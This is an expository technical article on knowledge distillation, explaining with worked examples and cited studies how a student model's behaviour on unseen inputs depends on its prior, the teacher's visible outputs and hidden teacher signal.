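# What determines a distilled student's behaviour on inputs never shown during distillation

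## What distillation trains and what it leaves open

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one, but a student can also be as large as its teacher or have the same design. The teacher produces an output for each input in a collection called the distillation set, and training adjusts the student's weights until its outputs on those inputs are close to the teacher's. Any input outside the set is an unseen input. Training supplies no target for unseen inputs, so something else must determine the student's outputs on them.

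*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and standard recipe. It also reports an early and still surprising result about unseen inputs, from an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The teacher, trained on all 60,000 training images, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when trained to match the teacher. The researchers then removed every 3 from the distillation set and distilled again.

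The student distilled without any 3s made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3, so it still recognised about 87% of the 3s. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for "3", a constant added to its score for that class, was much too low. Raising the bias by 3.5 cut the errors to 109, with only 14 on 3s, so the student then recognised 98.6% of them. Another student was distilled on only 7s and 8s and got 47.3% of the test images wrong. Lowering its biases for 7 and 8 reduced the error rate to 13.2%.

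Hinton and colleagues chose those bias shifts by looking at test performance, which tends to overstate accuracy slightly, but this doesn't seem to matter much. A small open-source reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”*, set the shift by matching how often 3s occur in the training data. Its student's accuracy on 3s rose from 91.9% to 97.8%, compared with 97.4% for the teacher. That was a single run, but the student started from different weights than the teacher and used no true labels.

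The experiment changed only the distillation set, so it doesn't show how much of the student's behaviour came from this particular teacher or from the student's own design. A different teacher might have produced nearly the same student, since any competent digit classifier's outputs will reflect that some 8s look a bit like 3s.

### Soft labels, hard labels and the loss

A classifier computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class $i$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

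$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A soft label is the full list of probabilities, while a hard label is a single answer, such as the top class.

Raising the temperature makes the small probabilities bigger. Suppose an image of an 8 gets a logit of 10 for "8", 4 for "3" and 1 for "1", and ignore the other digits. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0001, and a student could ignore all but the first with almost no effect on its loss. At $T=5$ they are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, so the resemblance to a 3 has a substantial effect on training. Hinton and colleagues give the example of two handwritten digits that both have the hard label "2". One has a probability of a millionth of being a 3 and a billionth of being a 7, and for the other these probabilities are reversed.

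The distillation loss measures how far the student's probabilities $p^s$ lie from the teacher's $p^t$, both at temperature $T$, averaged over the distillation set $D$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{T^2}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^t(x)\,\|\,p^s(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from softened labels, which shrink roughly as $1/T^2$. At very high temperatures the loss reduces to the squared difference between the two models' logits (after centring each set on zero), so the student has to match the scores of even the most implausible classes.

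Many distillation recipes add an ordinary loss on the true labels. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) train small models to identify which particle produced a spray of debris in a collider, with a weight of 0.7 on the teacher loss, 0.3 on the true-label loss, and a temperature of $T=2$. This is sensible engineering, but it makes it harder to tell what the teacher contributed.

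For a language model, the "classes" are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a soft label is a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Often the developer has only the teacher's text, so the student trains on hard labels. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) gives the loss for whole sequences as the average of $-\log P_s(y_t \mid x)$, which is higher when the student assigns a lower probability to the teacher's answer $y_t$ to prompt $x$. If the teacher samples its text from its full distribution at temperature 1, this loss differs on average from the KL loss only by a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Given enough of it, sampled text therefore carries the same information as the probabilities, but with far more noise. If the developer always takes the teacher's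 top answer instead, some of that information is lost, and more text doesn't recover it.

Ramesh and colleagues also compare two variants. One swaps the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The other trains partly on text the student has generated, with the teacher's probabilities as the target. This enlarges the distillation set, because a language model's input includes the preceding text.

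### Many students fit the same set

All these losses are averages over the distillation set. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that the objective therefore constrains only the outputs being compared on the sampled inputs, and that a good match there does not imply a match elsewhere.

A toy case shows how loose this is. Let the teacher be the function $t(x) = x$, and let the distillation set contain the inputs 0, 1 and 2. Every student of the form

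$$s(x) = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

has zero loss, whatever the number $c$, because the extra term vanishes at all three points. At $x=3$ the student outputs $3 + 6c$. That is 3 if $c$ is 0, 9 if $c$ is 1 and −3 if $c$ is −1. If the student's design allows only straight lines, then $c$ has to be 0 and the student matches the teacher everywhere. If the design leaves $c$ free, and $c$ is the only adjustable number, the loss is the same at every value, training never moves it, and it stays wherever it started.

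How much this matters depends on how far an unseen input is from the distillation set. For a student distilled on MNIST digits, a new MNIST image comes from the same distribution as that set. A photograph of a house number requires the same task in a shifted domain, while a photograph of a dog belongs to an unrelated domain. A question about animals is also from an unrelated domain for a language model distilled only on lists of numbers. The 3s missing from the distillation set fall between the same distribution and a shifted domain, because the handwriting and scanning are familiar but the class is not.

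### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. Accuracy is how often the student is right. The simplest measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of inputs on which the two models give the same top answer.

A student that copies its teacher less closely can be more accurate. Suppose a teacher classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and its student gives the same answers except on five of the teacher's ten mistakes, which it happens to get right. The student's accuracy is then 95%. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, saw this effect when they distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design, using only the teacher's labels. With a small distillation set, the student was more accurate than its teacher on test images. As they enlarged the set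 with synthetic images, the student matched its teacher more closely and its accuracy fell.

Agarwal and colleagues report a similar result when students also trained on true labels. All five of their student designs were about a tenth the size of the weakest of their six teachers, yet outperformed that teacher after learning from its outputs. They attribute this to the true labels and to a general steadying effect of soft labels. In language models, Ramesh and colleagues found no significant correlation between a student's score on mathematical reasoning and its agreement with the teacher. A student's accuracy is thus poor evidence of how much of the teacher's behaviour it has learned.

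### Telling the teacher's influence from the rest

A student's behaviour on an unseen input has three possible sources. The first is the student's prior, which is everything that shapes it apart from the teacher's outputs, namely its starting weights, architecture and training procedure. In the toy case, the prior determined the value of $c$. The second is the visible content of the teacher's answers, which is what a person could learn by reading them. If a teacher answers every arithmetic question in French, its student may well answer history questions in French too.

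The remaining candidate is hidden teacher signal, which is information about the teacher that its outputs carry but their visible content does not express. The best-known case is subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes in its background section (LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model's weights). A teacher prompted to be obsessed with cats writes lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes picks up the obsession. The line between visible and hidden is fairly clear for text but less clear for soft labels, where even a probability of one in a million on "3" can be read directly.

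Agreement alone cannot separate these sources. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with independently trained models. If one is right on 95% of inputs and another on 75%, both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 70%. A third model with 55% accuracy can agree with the best one on at most 60%. The 75% model is still no more a copy of the best one than the 55% model is, because all three were trained independently. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports an image-classification test in which a distilled student agreed with the teacher on 84.9% of test images, and a model trained without any teacher agreed with it on 84.7%.

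A control teacher can be used to test whether a student's behaviour on an unseen input depends on its teacher. Two students share the same starting weights, architecture, procedure and distillation inputs, and differ only in their teacher. If they differ on an unseen input by more than repeated runs with the same teacher do, the teacher affected the behaviour there. If they don't, the behaviour there doesn't depend on which of the two teachers was used. In the toy case, replacing the teacher $t(x)=x$ with $x + x(x-1)(x-2)$ leaves the labels at 0, 1 and 2 unchanged, so the student stays the same, even though the new teacher outputs 9 at $x=3$ where the old one output 3. A straight-line student therefore matches the old teacher at $x=3$ only by coincidence.

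In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this on real images. They trained a teacher to give the same answer when an image's colours change, then distilled it into a student using images with no such changes. The distilled student kept its answer on 82.1% of recoloured images, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher. To check whether any teacher would have this effect, they repeated the run with a teacher that had no colour training. The student's score dropped considerably, so the improvement came from the first teacher.

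Shared mistakes are especially useful evidence here, because two good models will agree on right answers anyway. Agarwal and colleagues compared the errors of students distilled from six teachers and found that students reproduce even mistakes that only their own teacher makes. Mason-Williams and colleagues count agreement separately on inputs the teacher gets right and inputs it gets wrong.

The choice of control determines what the comparison measures. If the control is another good teacher, both teachers may give the same answer on an unseen input. The test then finds no difference, though both students may have learned that answer by distillation. An uninformative target avoids this problem. Mason-Williams and colleagues replace the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class and keep the rest of the training the same. On a set of house-number photographs, students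 trained this way reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with at most 95.4% for distilled students and 95.2% for models trained with neither. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) found that students developed more useful internal features even by copying a teacher with random weights. Gains like these can't be knowledge passed on from the teacher, because the teacher was untrained. Separating hidden signal from visible content requires a control teacher whose answers read the same as the first teacher's.

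### Missing classes, with a control

Later work has tested the omitted-digit result in much this way. *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) compares two teachers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One is a standard classifier, with an accuracy of 75.6%. The other, at 75.2%, is the same kind of network after extra training that makes its soft labels vary more between images of the same class. The researchers removed 5 to 50 classes from the distillation set. Students of the standard teacher then recognised 0.2% to 2.7% of images from the missing classes, while students of the other teacher recognised 22% to 33%. The two groups of students did almost equally well on the remaining classes.

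So the teacher matters even for a class the student never trained on, and two teachers of nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in what they pass on. The 2015 result also has limits, since almost nothing transferred when the teacher was confident and the images were harder. These are raw accuracies, and a bias shift like the one for the 3s might raise the low figures somewhat.

Resemblance could still explain all of this. Some cats look a bit like dogs, and a soft label records how much. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, removed resemblance by assigning random labels from three classes to points in a plane. A teacher memorised all the labels. Students then trained on 60% of the points and were tested on the other 40%, where no prior could beat guessing because the labels follow no rule. Students trained on the class names alone scored about 30%,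 while those trained on the teacher's soft labels scored about 50%. With 20 classes the gap was wider, with scores of about 6% and about 66% respectively.

They also tested where the information is, using a larger network and 100 random classes. They first removed every input of one class from the distillation set, much as Hinton and colleagues removed the 3s, and the student's accuracy on that class stayed high. When they instead kept those inputs but erased the class's small probabilities from the soft labels of all the other inputs, accuracy on the class collapsed.

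## The linear case, where the answer is exact

A short formula gives a linear student's output on every possible input after distillation. A linear model scores an input $x$ by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results, which gives $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the list of weights. In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) worked out what such a student learns from a linear teacher with weights $w_*$ when both models sort inputs into two classes. The teacher's soft label for $x$ is $\sigma(w_* \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score into a probability. The student uses gradient descent with very small steps to reduce the distillation loss until it approaches zero.

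The theorem concerns a student whose weights all start at zero. After distillation, the student's weights are $Pw_*$, where $w_*$ is the teacher's weight vector and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the data span. The data span is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding distillation inputs, and $P$ takes any vector to the nearest point in it. If the distillation inputs span all $d$ dimensions of the input space, $P$ leaves $w_*$ unchanged, so the student has exactly the teacher's weights and matches the teacher on every input, including inputs that look nothing like the distillation set.

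If the inputs come from a distribution with a density, $d$ of them are enough to span the input space, because with probability one no input is a linear combination of the earlier ones. Real data often don't span the space. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so no number of digits can determine a linear student's weights on those pixels.

### Why the starting weights survive

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, give the version for a student with any starting weights $w_0$:

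$$w = w_0 + P(w_* - w_0)$$

The derivation is short. For distillation inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - \sigma(w_* \cdot x_i)\big)\, x_i$$

The bracket is the student's current error on $x_i$, a single number that multiplies $x_i$. Each gradient step therefore adds some multiple of each distillation input to the weights, so the total change $w - w_0$ lies in the data span, and the part of $w_0$ perpendicular to the span doesn't change. Training drives the loss to zero, so $w \cdot x_i = w_* \cdot x_i$ for every distillation input, and $w$ and $w_*$ have the same projection onto the span. The final weights are therefore the sum of $Pw_*$, which lies in the span, and $w_0 - Pw_0$, which is perpendicular to it. This is the formula above.

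Now split an unseen input into a part inside the data span and a part perpendicular to it, $x = x_{\text{in}} + x_{\text{out}}$. The student's score is

$$w \cdot x = w_* \cdot x_{\text{in}} + w_0 \cdot x_{\text{out}}$$

The student's output matches the teacher's on the part of an input inside the span of the training inputs, and stays what it was before training on the part outside. The component of the teacher's weights outside the span doesn't affect the teacher's labels, so it can't affect the student.

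With hard labels, each gradient step is still a combination of distillation inputs, so the part of the student's weights outside the span of those inputs keeps its starting value. Inside the span, the student no longer has to match the teacher's scores, because many different scores give the same top answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a student starts with weights $w_0 = (0,0,1)$, its teacher has weights $w_* = (2,1,3)$, and the distillation inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$. The gap $w_* - w_0$ is $(2,1,2)$. Because the two inputs are perpendicular, the projection of the gap onto their span is the sum of its projections onto each input. The projection onto $(1,0,0)$ is $(2,0,0)$. The projection onto $(0,1,1)$ is $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$ times that input, or $(0,1.5,1.5)$. Adding both to $w_0$ gives the distilled student's weights, $(2,1.5,2.5)$.

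| Input | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), in the distillation set | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1), in the distillation set | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1, −1), unseen | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1), unseen | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The input $(0,1,-1)$ is perpendicular to both distillation inputs, so the student's output on it stays at its original −1 however long it trains. The input $(0,0,1)$ is half of $(0,1,1)$ minus half of $(0,1,-1)$, so the student's output on it is half of the 4 it learned minus half of the −1 it started with, which is 2.5.

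A control teacher with weights $(2,4,0)$ confirms this. Its labels on the distillation set are still 2 and 4, so the student is the same, even though this teacher gives 4 on $(0,1,-1)$ and 0 on $(0,0,1)$. A teacher with weights $(2,1,5)$ does change the student, because it labels $(0,1,1)$ as 6. The student's score on $(0,0,1)$ then rises from 2.5 to 3.5, while its score on $(0,1,-1)$ stays at −1. Changing the prior does change the score on $(0,1,-1)$. With the original labels, a student that starts from zero ends at $(2,2,2)$ and gives 0 on that input.

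Phuong and Lampert also prove that, for a student starting from zero, adding distillation inputs never widens the angle between its weights and the teacher's. But distillation can move the student's output away from the teacher's on individual inputs. On $(0,2,-1)$, the teacher and the untrained student both give −1, while the distilled student gives 0.5, which puts the input in the other class. Before training, the student's errors on the inside and outside parts of this input happened to cancel, and distillation corrected only one of them.

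### How much the uncovered directions matter

A student can agree with its teacher on most inputs from the same distribution long before the distillation set covers every dimension. Phuong and Lampert bound the expected rate of disagreement. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that a random input makes an angle of at least $\theta$ with the line along the teacher's weights. For $n$ distillation inputs, with $n$ below $d$, and any angle $\beta$ up to $\pi/2$,

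$$\text{expected disagreement} \le p(\beta) + p(\pi/2 - \beta)^n$$

The term $p(\beta)$ covers inputs close to the teacher's decision boundary, where a small error in the weights can flip the answer. The other term, $p(\pi/2-\beta)^n$, is the chance that none of the $n$ distillation inputs points close enough to the direction of the teacher's weights. If no inputs fall within some angle of the boundary, one can choose $\beta$ so that $p(\beta) = 0$, and the bound then falls exponentially with $n$. With $p(\pi/2-\beta) = 0.9$, for example, 50 inputs reduce the bound to about 0.5%, even if the inputs have a thousand features.

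The student's weights in the uncovered directions can still affect its behaviour on new inputs. In an experiment on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, Phuong and Lampert used 100 distillation images, which span at most 100 of the 784 dimensions of pixel space. They took the weights that gradient descent finds and added random vectors perpendicular to the data span, up to 90 times as long as the original weight vector. All the resulting students fit the distillation set perfectly, but those with larger additions generally disagreed with the teacher more often on test images. Starting the weights at or near zero is therefore a useful prior here, because it keeps noise out of the directions that the labels don't constrain.

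### Wide networks in the kernel regime

The output of a neural network is not linear in its input, but in a very wide network it is almost linear in the weights. With so many weights, each has to move only slightly to change the output, so the trained network stays close to a first-order approximation around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \phi(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

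Here $f_0$ is the untrained student, and $\phi(x)$ lists how sensitive its output on $x$ is to each weight. This is a linear model with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$, so the projection argument applies again. Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, use it to show that distillation moves the weights only within the span of the vectors $\phi(x_i)$ for the distillation inputs. In terms of outputs, the fully trained student is

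$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(f_T(X) - f_0(X)\big)$$

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao et al., 2019) derives this expression for ordinary labels and a squared loss. Distillation replaces the labels with the teacher's scores.

$X$ is the list of distillation inputs, and $f_T(X) - f_0(X)$ is the list of differences between the teacher's and the untrained student's outputs on them. The neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, measures how much a small training step that raises the output on $x'$ also raises the output on $x$. $K(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between the unseen input and each distillation input, and $K(X,X)$ is the table of values among the distillation inputs. The inverse of $K(X,X)$ corrects for overlap, so that ten nearly identical photographs don't count ten times.

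Multiplying the two kernel factors gives one coefficient $a_i(x)$ for each distillation input:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i(x)\,\big(f_T(x_i) - f_0(x_i)\big)$$

The coefficients depend on the inputs and on the student's architecture and starting weights, but not on the teacher. So the student's prior determines how much each of the teacher's answers contributes to the student's output at $x$. Replacing the original teacher with a control teacher changes that output by exactly the sum over $i$ of $a_i(x)$ times the difference between the two teachers' scores on $x_i$.

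In the worked example, the kernel is the dot product of two inputs. For $(0,0,1)$ the coefficients are 0 and 0.5, the gap on $(0,1,1)$ is 3, and the output is $1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.5$, as before. Now suppose a second student is the same except that it multiplies the third feature by 3 internally and starts with a weight of 1/3 on it. Before training, the two students give identical outputs on every input. But training changes the second student's response to the third feature more, so its coefficient for $(0,1,1)$ at the input $(0,1,-1)$ is −0.8 instead of 0. After distillation from the original teacher, the second student's output at $(0,1,-1)$ is $-1 - 0.8 \times 3 = -3.4$, while the first student's is still −1 and the teacher's is −2.

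In the extreme case where the kernel is zero between any two different inputs, the student memorises the teacher's answers on the distillation set and behaves everywhere else as it did before distillation. *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation* (Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) shows that with such a kernel, its bound on the student's error doesn't shrink to zero however large the distillation set gets. The paper also describes the trained network in the general case as the starting function plus the smallest correction that fits the targets, where the kernel determines how the correction's size is measured.

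A linear student matches a linear teacher everywhere in the span of the distillation data because both map a linear combination of inputs to the same combination of their outputs. A network teacher may not have this property. If $\phi(x)$ is a linear combination of the vectors for the distillation inputs, the teacher's labels still determine the student's output at $x$, but the teacher's own output there can differ.

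The student's outputs also depend on the starting function $f_0$, which is random for a randomly initialised network. Lee and colleagues derived the average and spread of outputs across random starts. Throughout training, their predictions closely matched the results from 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units. A control-teacher comparison therefore has to hold the starting weights fixed.

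The formula also covers distillation that mixes in true labels, at least for students wide enough to fit every target. Ji and Zhu show that each of the student's scores on the distillation set then settles at a compromise between the teacher's score and the true label, and this compromise replaces $f_T(x_i)$ in the formula. But they found the disagreement bound for linear students of little use in wide networks, because nearly all the vectors $\phi(x)$ are almost perpendicular to the weight change the student has to learn, so the bound allows disagreement on every input. They derive a tighter bound, but it is also loose for small distillation sets.

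### What limited capacity and early stopping change

So far the student could represent the teacher's answers. Dang and colleagues model a smaller student by confining its weights to a subspace, and in their formula for it $P$ projects only onto the part of the data span that lies in that subspace. This formula doesn't hold in general. If the third weight of the student in the worked example is frozen at its starting value of 1, the formula predicts final weights of $(2,1,1)$, which give 2 on $(0,1,1)$ where the teacher gives 4. The loss isn't zero at those weights, so training continues until they reach $(2,3,1)$, which fit both labels.

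The teacher's label on $(0,1,1)$ includes the contribution of the teacher's third weight. The student can't copy that weight, so it compensates by changing its second weight. This limited capacity lets the label affect the student's output on $(0,1,-1)$ too, moving it from −1 to 2, further from the teacher's −2.

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, study a smaller student that sees only some of the teacher's input features. Their models include linear and logistic regression, with enough data that a single setting of the student's weights fits best. The student reaches that setting from any starting weights, so this part of the prior has no effect. They prove that training on the true labels leads to the same weights, because their teacher is the best fit to those labels using all the features. The only difference is that distillation reaches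 them with less noise. Comparing the distilled student with one trained on true labels would therefore show no teacher influence on any input, seen or unseen. This depends on the teacher being optimal. If the teacher had a quirk, the student would pick up as much of it as the student's features could express.

A smaller network doesn't necessarily fit worse, either. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Knowledge Distillation* (Rahbar, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2020) studies a student built from a random fraction of a very wide teacher's hidden units. The student fits the teacher's outputs exactly when it trains on them alone. If it must also match those hidden units, the paper's bound on the student's final error grows as the fraction shrinks.

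Early stopping leaves the student partway between its prior and the full formula. For a squared loss, Lee and colleagues' solution at training time $t$ and learning rate $\eta$ has an extra factor between the inverse kernel and the gaps:

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta K(X,X)\,t}\big)\big(f_T(X) - f_0(X)\big)$$

The factor starts at zero and approaches the identity matrix $I$, fastest for the patterns of gaps across the distillation set that have the largest eigenvalues of $K(X,X)$. In the worked example, the eigenvalues are 1 for $(1,0,0)$ and 2 for $(0,1,1)$. When the student has closed half of its gap on $(1,0,0)$, it has closed three quarters of its gap on $(0,1,1)$. If it stops there, its weights are $(1, 1.125, 2.125)$. It gives 3.25 on $(0,1,1)$ instead of 4, and 2.125 on $(0,0,1)$ instead of 2.5. On $(0,1,-1)$ it gives −1, as it would at any stopping time.

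A student stopped early therefore learns the part of the teacher's answers that lies along the strongest directions in the data and misses the finer detail. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) reports the same ordering in a small nonlinear network trained on MNIST. The first-layer weights settled sooner along the directions in which the images vary most, and this tendency was stronger in distilled students than in the teacher, which had trained on hard labels.

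### Where features change during training

All of this assumes that $\phi(x)$, and therefore the kernel, stays fixed during training, which Rahbar and colleagues call the kernel hypothesis. Even a linear network can violate it. Suppose the linear student has one hidden unit, so that its weights are a product $w = a\,b$, where $a$ is a single number and $b$ has one entry per feature. Gradient steps still change $b$ only within the data span. But they also change $a$, which rescales the part of $w$ outside the span.

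Suppose that $a$ and the length of $b$ both start at 0.1 in the worked example. To fit the labels, $a$ has to grow to about 1.9, which multiplies the student's initial output on $(0,1,-1)$ by about 19. If the teacher's weights were twice as large, the factor would be about 26. So the teacher now affects the student's output on an input that has no overlap with the distillation set, but only by magnifying the student's initial output. Phuong and Lampert prove that, in linear networks of any depth, sufficiently small starting weights keep this growth within any chosen limit.

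In a nonlinear network, training can change the features themselves. An unseen input that did not overlap with the distillation set at the start may come to overlap with it, and the coefficients $a_i(x)$ then depend on the teacher too. Harutyunyan and colleagues observed this kind of change when they trained students on the outputs of a series of teacher checkpoints, from early to late in the teacher's training. The students' kernels came to resemble the teacher's, which means the students learned which inputs the teacher treats as similar, and a student with a fixed kernel could not have done this.

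The formula's error for a real network depends on the network's size and training. Lee and colleagues prove that, with a squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The error grows with the number of training inputs. They found close agreement even for a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Agreement was worse late in training with hard labels and the usual classification loss, because some logits then grow without limit. Soft labels give the logits finite targets, so this should be less of a problem in distillation. Still, Lee and colleagues warn that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linear regime.

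Recent work on hidden teacher signals has the same limit. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, use the kernel to show how a single training step on one output can improve a different output when student and teacher share starting weights. Over many steps the weights drift, and the algebra is no longer exact. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, computed in advance how well a student's first step aligns with the change that training had made to its teacher. In a small digit classifier, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with how much students later picked up from their teachers. In pretrained language models, a preference for a single token passed to the student even without shared starting weights, so a score based on those weights could not explain the transfer.

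## How closely students match teachers on held-out inputs

A linear student whose distillation inputs span the input space learns its teacher's exact weights. There is no such guarantee for an ordinary deep network, so researchers have to measure how closely it matches its teacher. They mostly use held-out inputs, which come from the same distribution as the distillation set but which neither model has trained on. A student is more likely to match its teacher on these than on any other unseen inputs.

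Most later work on fidelity starts from the study by Stanton and colleagues. The student models in that study trained only on the teacher's soft labels. In many of the experiments, the student also had the same architecture as its teacher, a setting called self-distillation. A perfect copy is possible in this setting because the student could end up with the teacher's weights.

### A digit network and an image network

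The easy case was LeNet-5, a small five-layer network, on MNIST digits. The teacher trained on only 200 images and reached 84% to 86% test accuracy. With the full training set, every network would have scored above 99%, and any two would have agreed on almost every test image. The student then trained on the teacher's labels for all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 more from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test images. The teacher was wrong on about 15% of the test images, so the student must have repeated more than nine in ten of its mistakes.

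The harder case was ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to its distillation set. Even with 50,000 of them, a student with exactly the same capacity agreed with the teacher on fewer than 80% of test images.

Other networks and data gave similar results. Agreement was 85.5% on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and 86.5% for a text model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, which is unimpressive for a task with only two possible answers. With VGG networks, an older design, agreement never passed 85%. Making the student larger helped little. When the teacher was an ensemble (several networks whose predictions are averaged), increasing the student from 20 to 56 layers added 2 or 3 points of agreement, and increasing it from 56 to 110 improved its accuracy but not its agreement.

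Ensembles were easier to copy than single networks. When the teacher had five networks instead of one, agreement rose to 88.4% on ImageNet and 90.8% on film reviews. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths the scores of unlikely classes. It also cancels some of the individual networks' quirks, so the student has fewer to learn.

### Identifiability: whether the data single out the teacher

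One explanation for low fidelity is that functions other than the teacher can also match its outputs on the distillation set, as in the toy case with the free number $c$. Stanton and colleagues call this the identifiability hypothesis. If this is the main cause, more inputs or better-chosen ones should fix the problem.

One study distilled a teacher made of five ResNet-56 networks under several augmentation policies, which create new inputs by altering existing images. Mixup, which blends two images and uses the teacher's prediction on the blend as the target, gave the highest fidelity, with student and teacher agreeing on 86% of test images at temperature 4. Ordinary flips and small shifts gave 84.5% at the same temperature, so the extra variety added only about 1.5 percentage points. Images of random noise and photographs of house numbers made the student worse on every measure. In principle,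 each additional label should rule out some students that don't match the teacher, so something other than a shortage of labels must have limited the match.

A teacher has often memorised its training images, so its labels for them may be a poor guide to how it treats new ones. To test the effect of fresh data, they split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on the same half, the other half, or both. Students distilled on the fresh half matched their teacher better on test images but were less accurate than those distilled on the teacher's own half. Using both halves gave the best results, with agreement of about 85% at most.

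Even these figures overstate what the student learned from its particular teacher. Stanton and colleagues used the same procedure to train a second student from an independently trained control teacher, then measured how often that student agreed with the original teacher. In many cases it agreed nearly as often as the student trained to copy the original teacher, which implies that much of the 85% reflects what any good teacher would have taught. This is perhaps to be expected with ensembles, because two averages over five networks resemble each other more than two single networks do.

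### Optimisation: whether training finds the copy

The rival hypothesis is that the student disagrees with the teacher on test images because it hasn't learned to match it on the distillation set. With 50,000 synthetic images added to that set, the ResNet-56 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 95% of it. Agreement on images augmented with rotations, vertical flips or colour changes was lower, between 80% and 90%. With all three combined, it was about 60% in self-distillation.

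On images the teacher has memorised, its labels are confident and close to the true ones, so they are easy to fit but contain little information about this particular teacher. Its labels on unfamiliar images are softer and more informative, but the student has more trouble fitting them. Student and teacher agreed least on the distillation set under the policy that combined all three alterations, yet they agreed more on test images than under some policies that the student fitted more closely.

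Identifiability accounts for much of the low fidelity that Stanton and colleagues report, although they call optimisation a root cause. With only flips and shifts as augmentation, their ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly on the distillation set but still disagreed with it on roughly 15% of test images, so a failure to fit the labels can't explain the gap. Optimisation difficulties do explain why the obvious remedy, adding more varied inputs, improves fidelity so little.

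### Starting closer to the teacher

To study the fitting problem by itself, Stanton and colleagues used a smaller network, ResNet-20, in self-distillation. They replaced its batch normalisation layers, which store running statistics of the network's activations, because two networks with identical weights can give different outputs if their stored statistics differ. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the distillation set after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. Adam, another common optimiser, did worse.

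A perfect solution exists, namely the teacher's own final weights $\theta_t$. So they started the student part of the way there, from a mix with random weights $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

At $\lambda = 0.25$ or below, the student settled on a poor fit and disagreed with the teacher on much of the distillation set. At $\lambda = 0.375$, the loss fell to its best possible value and agreement jumped to nearly 100%, where it stayed for larger values. Plots of the loss show that gradient descent from a distant start gets stuck in a separate basin (a region of weights with its own low point), while from the closer start it reaches the teacher's basin. In the linear case, every starting point leads to a perfect fit on the distillation set, so the linear formulas don't capture this effect of the student's prior.

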